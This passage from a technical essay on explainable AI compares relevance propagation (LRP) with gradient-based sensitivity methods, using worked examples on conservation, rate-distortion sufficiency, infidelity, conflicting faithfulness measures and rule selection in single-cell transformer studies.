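| Image regions, 2015 | Yes | No | Yes | Sign splitting |
| Deleted words, 2016 | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Local renormalization, 2016 | No | No | Yes | Normalization, sign splitting |
| Sensitivity-n, 2017 | No | Yes | Yes | Activation functions |
| LSTM arithmetic, 2019 | Yes | Yes | With a gate rule | Gates |
| CLEVR-XAI scenes, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sign splitting |
| Constant attention, 2022 | No | Yes | With other rules | Normalization, attention |
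| Subject of a verb, 2025 | Yes | Yes | With other rules | None |
| Relevance patching, 2025 | No | Yes | With other rules | None |
| Lorenz-63, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sign splitting, in one layer |

For relevance patching, "gradient times input" means the gradient times a difference between two activations. In the verb experiment, the two relevance methods differ in how they split products and in whether they propagate through the softmax.

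The two experiments that did most to establish relevance propagation, one on image regions and one on deleted words, did not include a comparison with gradient times input. They therefore can't show that the backward pass has to follow special rules.

Only LSTM arithmetic, CLEVR-XAI and Lorenz-63 have an entry in every column, and each has another weakness. On LSTM arithmetic, gradient times input matched the best LRP rule, but the correct answer there is linear. On CLEVR-XAI, the researchers chose how to combine color channels separately for each method, so the comparison also reflects that choice. On Lorenz-63, the reference relevance was itself gradient times input.

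Whether the sign helps depends on the test. The cleanest test is a benchmark that didn't include LRP, in which Hooker and colleagues squared their signed gradients and changed nothing else. The maps went from worse than random to slightly better than random. In the word experiment, however, the missing sign hurt sensitivity analysis.

### Four meanings of "keeps information"

Even with every control in place, one would still have to decide what it means for a map to keep information. The experiments in the table use the phrase, or something like it, in at least four senses. Each sense has a test, and a map can do well on each test without being a good explanation:

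| Meaning | Test | A map that does well too easily |
|---|---|---|
| The scores add up to the output | Add them up | Equal shares for all inputs |
| The ranking predicts the effects of removal | Remove inputs in order | A blurred copy of another map |
| One can recover the class or the upper layers' state from the map | Compare maps for different classes | Any map with the class number written into a corner pixel |
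| The selected inputs suffice to reproduce the output | Keep them and randomize the rest | One that selects every input |

Conservation is the weakest evidence that a rule keeps explanatory information, because dividing the score equally among all inputs also conserves the total. The resulting map depends only on the score, so any two images with the same score get the same map. Conservation isn't necessary for a good ranking of inputs either. For a product of two inputs, gradient times input gives relevance values that add up to twice the score, and halving them would correct the total without changing the ranking.

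Conservation and recovery can also conflict. The positive-only rule conserves relevance but produces nearly the same map for a zebra as for an elephant. Gradient maps for two classes differ clearly, even though the gradient does not conserve relevance. Noise also makes maps differ, however, so a difference between two maps doesn't quite establish that they contain recoverable information. A stricter test would train a separate classifier to predict the explained class from the map alone. Rong and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a network on removal masks alone. But the outline of the object in a mask can be enough to identify the class, so the network's high accuracy is only weak evidence that the map depends on the explained class.

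### Reproducing the output from a few inputs

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, gave sufficiency a precise definition. They borrowed it from the theory of lossy compression, which studies how much of a signal one can discard before the reconstruction gets too bad. Let $\Phi$ be the classifier, $x$ the input and $S$ a set of inputs to keep. Form a new input $y$ that equals $x$ on $S$ and has random values everywhere else. The distortion is the expected squared change in the score,

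$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\big)^2\right],$$

and the rate-distortion function is the size of the smallest set that keeps the distortion below a limit $\epsilon$:

$$R(\epsilon) = \min\{|S| : D(S) \le \epsilon\}.$$

*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) describes the idea as a game. Alice has a picture that the classifier labels "monkey" and may send Bob only a few pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the same classifier. Alice should send the pixels that bring his result closest to hers.

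Sufficiency differs from sensitivity to removal even in tiny examples. One example is a circuit that outputs 1 if $x_1$ is on, or if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both on. When all three are on, switching off any single input leaves the output at 1, so every leave-one-out score is zero. But keeping $x_1$ alone guarantees an output of 1, so the distortion is zero. Keeping only $x_2$ and randomizing the others with fair coin flips gives the right output three times out of four, for a distortion of 0.125.

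Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest such set, for $d$ inputs and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Keeping every input already guarantees a factor of $d$. The result describes the worst case over all circuits that a rectifier network can represent, and trained networks may be easier. Still, it suggests that no fast backward pass, linear or nonlinear, can reliably find small sufficient sets on every network.

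They therefore use a heuristic called rate-distortion explanation, which gives each input feature a score between 0 and 1, blends the input with noise according to those scores, and searches for scores that keep both the distortion and their sum low. To compare it with other methods, they start with a random input, restore the original values in the order each map ranks them, and record how quickly the model's output returns to its original value.

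They ran this test on 50 handwritten digits from MNIST and 50 color photographs from STL-10, with 512 random fills per digit and 64 per photograph. They compared their own method with several others, including LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and sensitivity analysis. On the digits, distortion fell fastest with their method. On the photographs, their method also did best when only a few inputs had been restored, but not at every stage. They plot curves for LRP and sensitivity analysis but give no figures for them and don't discuss which of the two did better. The 2021 follow-up reuses these curves and reports only that its new variants clearly beat all the older methods. So neither study shows that relevance does better than sensitivity, although their test measures sufficiency more directly than any of the removal tests.

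It also matters how one turns a signed map into a ranking. In the linear model from the first section, the inputs contribute 4, 1, −3 and 0 to an output of 2. Suppose that all inputs start at zero and we restore them in order:

| Order | After one | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By relevance (1, 2, 4, 3) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| By absolute relevance (1, 3, 2, 4) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
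| By sensitivity (4, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | −3 | −2 | 2 |

Ranking by relevance overshoots, because it leaves the counter-evidence until last. Ranking by absolute relevance reproduces the output after three inputs. On the 2015 removal measure (AOPC), however, the signed ranking scores 3.2 and the absolute ranking only 1.8. The two tests prefer different rankings of the same exact contributions. (The difference should shrink when the output is a probability close to 1, which leaves little room to overshoot.)

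### Small changes

Sensitivity analysis also comes last in this table, but it accurately describes how the model responds to input changes. Raising each input in the linear example separately by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.5, and sensitivity analysis ranks these changes correctly. Relevance gives input 4 a score of zero because the input is already zero and removing it changes nothing, even though raising it has the largest effect.

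In a nonlinear network, the derivative also becomes less accurate as the change gets larger. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that people usually want to know what happens when a feature disappears or changes a lot, and that a gradient can show this only if the model is roughly linear over a change of that size. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that it is. This is a good reason not to substitute gradients for removing a feature, but it isn't a reason to avoid them for small changes, such as the measurement errors in the Lorenz-63 example.

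A test can favor sensitivity just as strongly as removal tests favor relevance. One established measure, explanation infidelity, treats an attribution $\phi$ as a prediction of how much the model's score $s$ will fall when the input changes by $I$:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\right].$$

Lower infidelity is better. For a linear model, the signed gradient has an infidelity of zero for any change to the inputs. If each change lowers one input by 1, with all four inputs equally likely, the example's relevance scores have an infidelity of 8.75, because the formula treats each score as a rate per unit of change, but relevance is an amount. As with removal, the definition of the measure determines which method does better. Taking absolute values of the gradient, as most sensitivity maps do, raises its infidelity from 0 to 9, so the sign matters here too.

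### Measures that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can each rank a different explanation of the same output highest. The measures are infidelity; comprehensiveness, the drop in score after deleting the selected inputs; and sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those inputs. This version of sufficiency deletes the remaining inputs instead of randomizing them.

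Their example has four features, all switched on, and a score of 20. Switching off one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three attributions, and apply comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the two highest-ranked features of each:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
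| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution in the top row predicts every single-feature removal exactly but does worst on both other measures, because the features interact. Features 1 and 2 together produce a score of only 1, while features 3 and 4 together produce 6. The model is otherwise ordinary, since switching a feature on never lowers its score.

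This proves that disagreement is possible. It doesn't show how often real attribution methods swap ranks, but Blücher and colleagues had already found such reversals between LRP and Integrated Gradients when they changed how removed features were filled in or the order of removal.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response by the model, and how to combine the results. They argue that "faithfulness" leaves these choices open, because a list of scores can be interpreted in different ways. It might mean that the prediction depends on the top features, that those features are enough for it, or that the scores predict certain changes. On this view, there is no single correct measure, and researchers have to justify their choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation.

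Their argument fits the comparison between relevance and sensitivity well. AOPC measures the drop in the model's score, so finding an input that opposes the class lowers the result. Another of their eight measures, the prediction gap on important features, uses the absolute change, so finding such an input raises it. Scoring the removals in the linear example by absolute change raises sensitivity analysis from −0.6 to 1.4 and leaves relevance at 3.2. Relevance still scores higher, but its lead falls by about half, even though the maps and the model are unchanged.

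Still, some measures suit a given purpose better than others. A map that barely changes with the class being explained can't show why the network predicted that class rather than another, even if it does well on a removal test.

### Removals the model has seen in training

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs want to restrict which removals count as evidence. They call an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. They argue that without such training, the model's response to a missing input shows how the model extrapolates, not what role the input plays.

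Their own language model, Steerling-8B, meets the training condition by design. During training, a mask symbol replaces random tokens and the model learns to restore them, so masked tokens are a normal part of its input. The importance of a token is the change in the output's score when the mask replaces it. They have an interest in a definition that ordinary models fail, since they are presenting their own product. But the definition does address the main weakness of the image experiments, which is that the patches were unfamiliar to the model.

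Applied to relevance propagation, the prediction condition is stricter than most of the tests so far. A ranking test uses only the order of the scores, and a correlation is unaffected by their scale. The prediction condition sets a tolerance on the predicted change, so the scores' size and scale both matter, and a rule that halves every product would need a justification for the factor of one half.

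Training on masks still doesn't settle what removal should mean. A model that has learned to restore masked tokens can probably guess a redundant word from its context, so masking that word may change little even if the model normally uses it. The rate-distortion studies faced a similar problem. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes extensions of the framework that draw the random values from distributions closer to real data. Macdonald and colleagues used simple Gaussian noise in 2021 because more realistic replacement values can be "detrimental for uncovering the reasoning of a classifier".

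For example, suppose a model reads only $x_1$, but $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. If we keep $x_2$ and fill in $x_1$ realistically, we restore $x_1$ exactly and the output doesn't change. $x_2$ then looks sufficient even though the model ignores it. Filling in $x_1$ with independent noise avoids this mistake but creates pairs of values that never occur in the data. When inputs are strongly correlated, no filling seems to avoid both problems, so it is safer to report results for both kinds.

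### Choosing the rules with the test

Relevance propagation offers many rules, and researchers often choose among them with the same test they then use to compare methods. In an extreme case from the rate-distortion work, one of the 2021 variants searches directly for the ranking with the lowest average distortion, which is what the test measures. It did best on MNIST, "as expected". Optimizing this measure is fine for a method whose stated goal is low distortion, but the result is not independent evidence that its maps explain the network better.

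Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, provide a more typical example. They studied transformers that read the activity of genes in a single cell. A linear classifier on top of each model predicts the cell's type, and LRP gives each gene a share of that prediction. To check the scores, they removed genes in both orders and measured the area between the two curves, written $\Delta A$ (higher is better). These are the results for two versions of a model called Cell2Sentence and for another called scGPT:

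| Method | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | scGPT, blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention held constant | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, attention propagated | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

They used $\Delta A$ to choose LRP over the other methods and then to choose the combination of rules for each model. They held attention constant for the Gemma2 version and propagated relevance through it for the other two, which is the higher-scoring choice in each column.

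Such a choice favors LRP in two ways. First, it tends to pick a combination whose score is too high by chance. If several combinations are equally good and their measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the higher of two scores will on average be 0.56$\sigma$ too high, and the highest of ten 1.54$\sigma$ too high. A method with only one setting does not benefit from this. Second, it fits LRP to the measure used. A combination chosen for a high $\Delta A$ may really have a high $\Delta A$ on any set of cells and still do worse than another combination on, say, distinguishing two cell types.

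Both LRP variants beat every competitor on all three models, so the choice between them doesn't explain the overall result. The choice matters most for the Pythia version, where the lead over Integrated Gradients is 0.038 with one variant and 0.123 with the other. The paper doesn't state how many other combinations the researchers tried. Integrated Gradients might also have gained from tuning, since its score on scGPT is far below random and its score in the CLEVR-XAI benchmark depended heavily on the reference image.

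The study includes a check on independent sets of cells, but for a different model, which combines scGPT with a second network, STATE, to predict how a cell responds when an experimenter alters one gene. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ranked the genes by relevance in some cells and removed them in others, which gave a $\Delta A$ of 0.491 or 0.508, depending on how they computed relevance. The ranking therefore carries over to new cells. But they tested no competing methods on this model, and the check doesn't apply to the cell-type results in the table. Testing on new cells would in any case remove only the effect of luck, not the fit to $\Delta A$.

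Two other checks on the combined model are more helpful. Replacing one attention rule with the other in STATE left the gene rankings almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946, so at least that choice of rule made little difference. The second check deleted the input that identifies the gene the experimenter altered, and the sizes of the resulting changes in output had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the relevance of that input. This second check compares relevance with a measured effect and doesn't involve $\Delta A$.

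For the cell-type models, the study also compares relevance scores with lists of marker genes that biologists use to recognize each type of cell. The researchers compiled these lists without looking at the models' predictions. Ranking genes by relevance recovered the markers much better than ranking them by how active they were. This comparison doesn't directly measure faithfulness, because a model could predict a cell's type correctly without relying on the known markers. But it played no part in choosing the rules, and the researchers could easily have run Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on the same lists to see whether LRP's lead holds up on a second measure.
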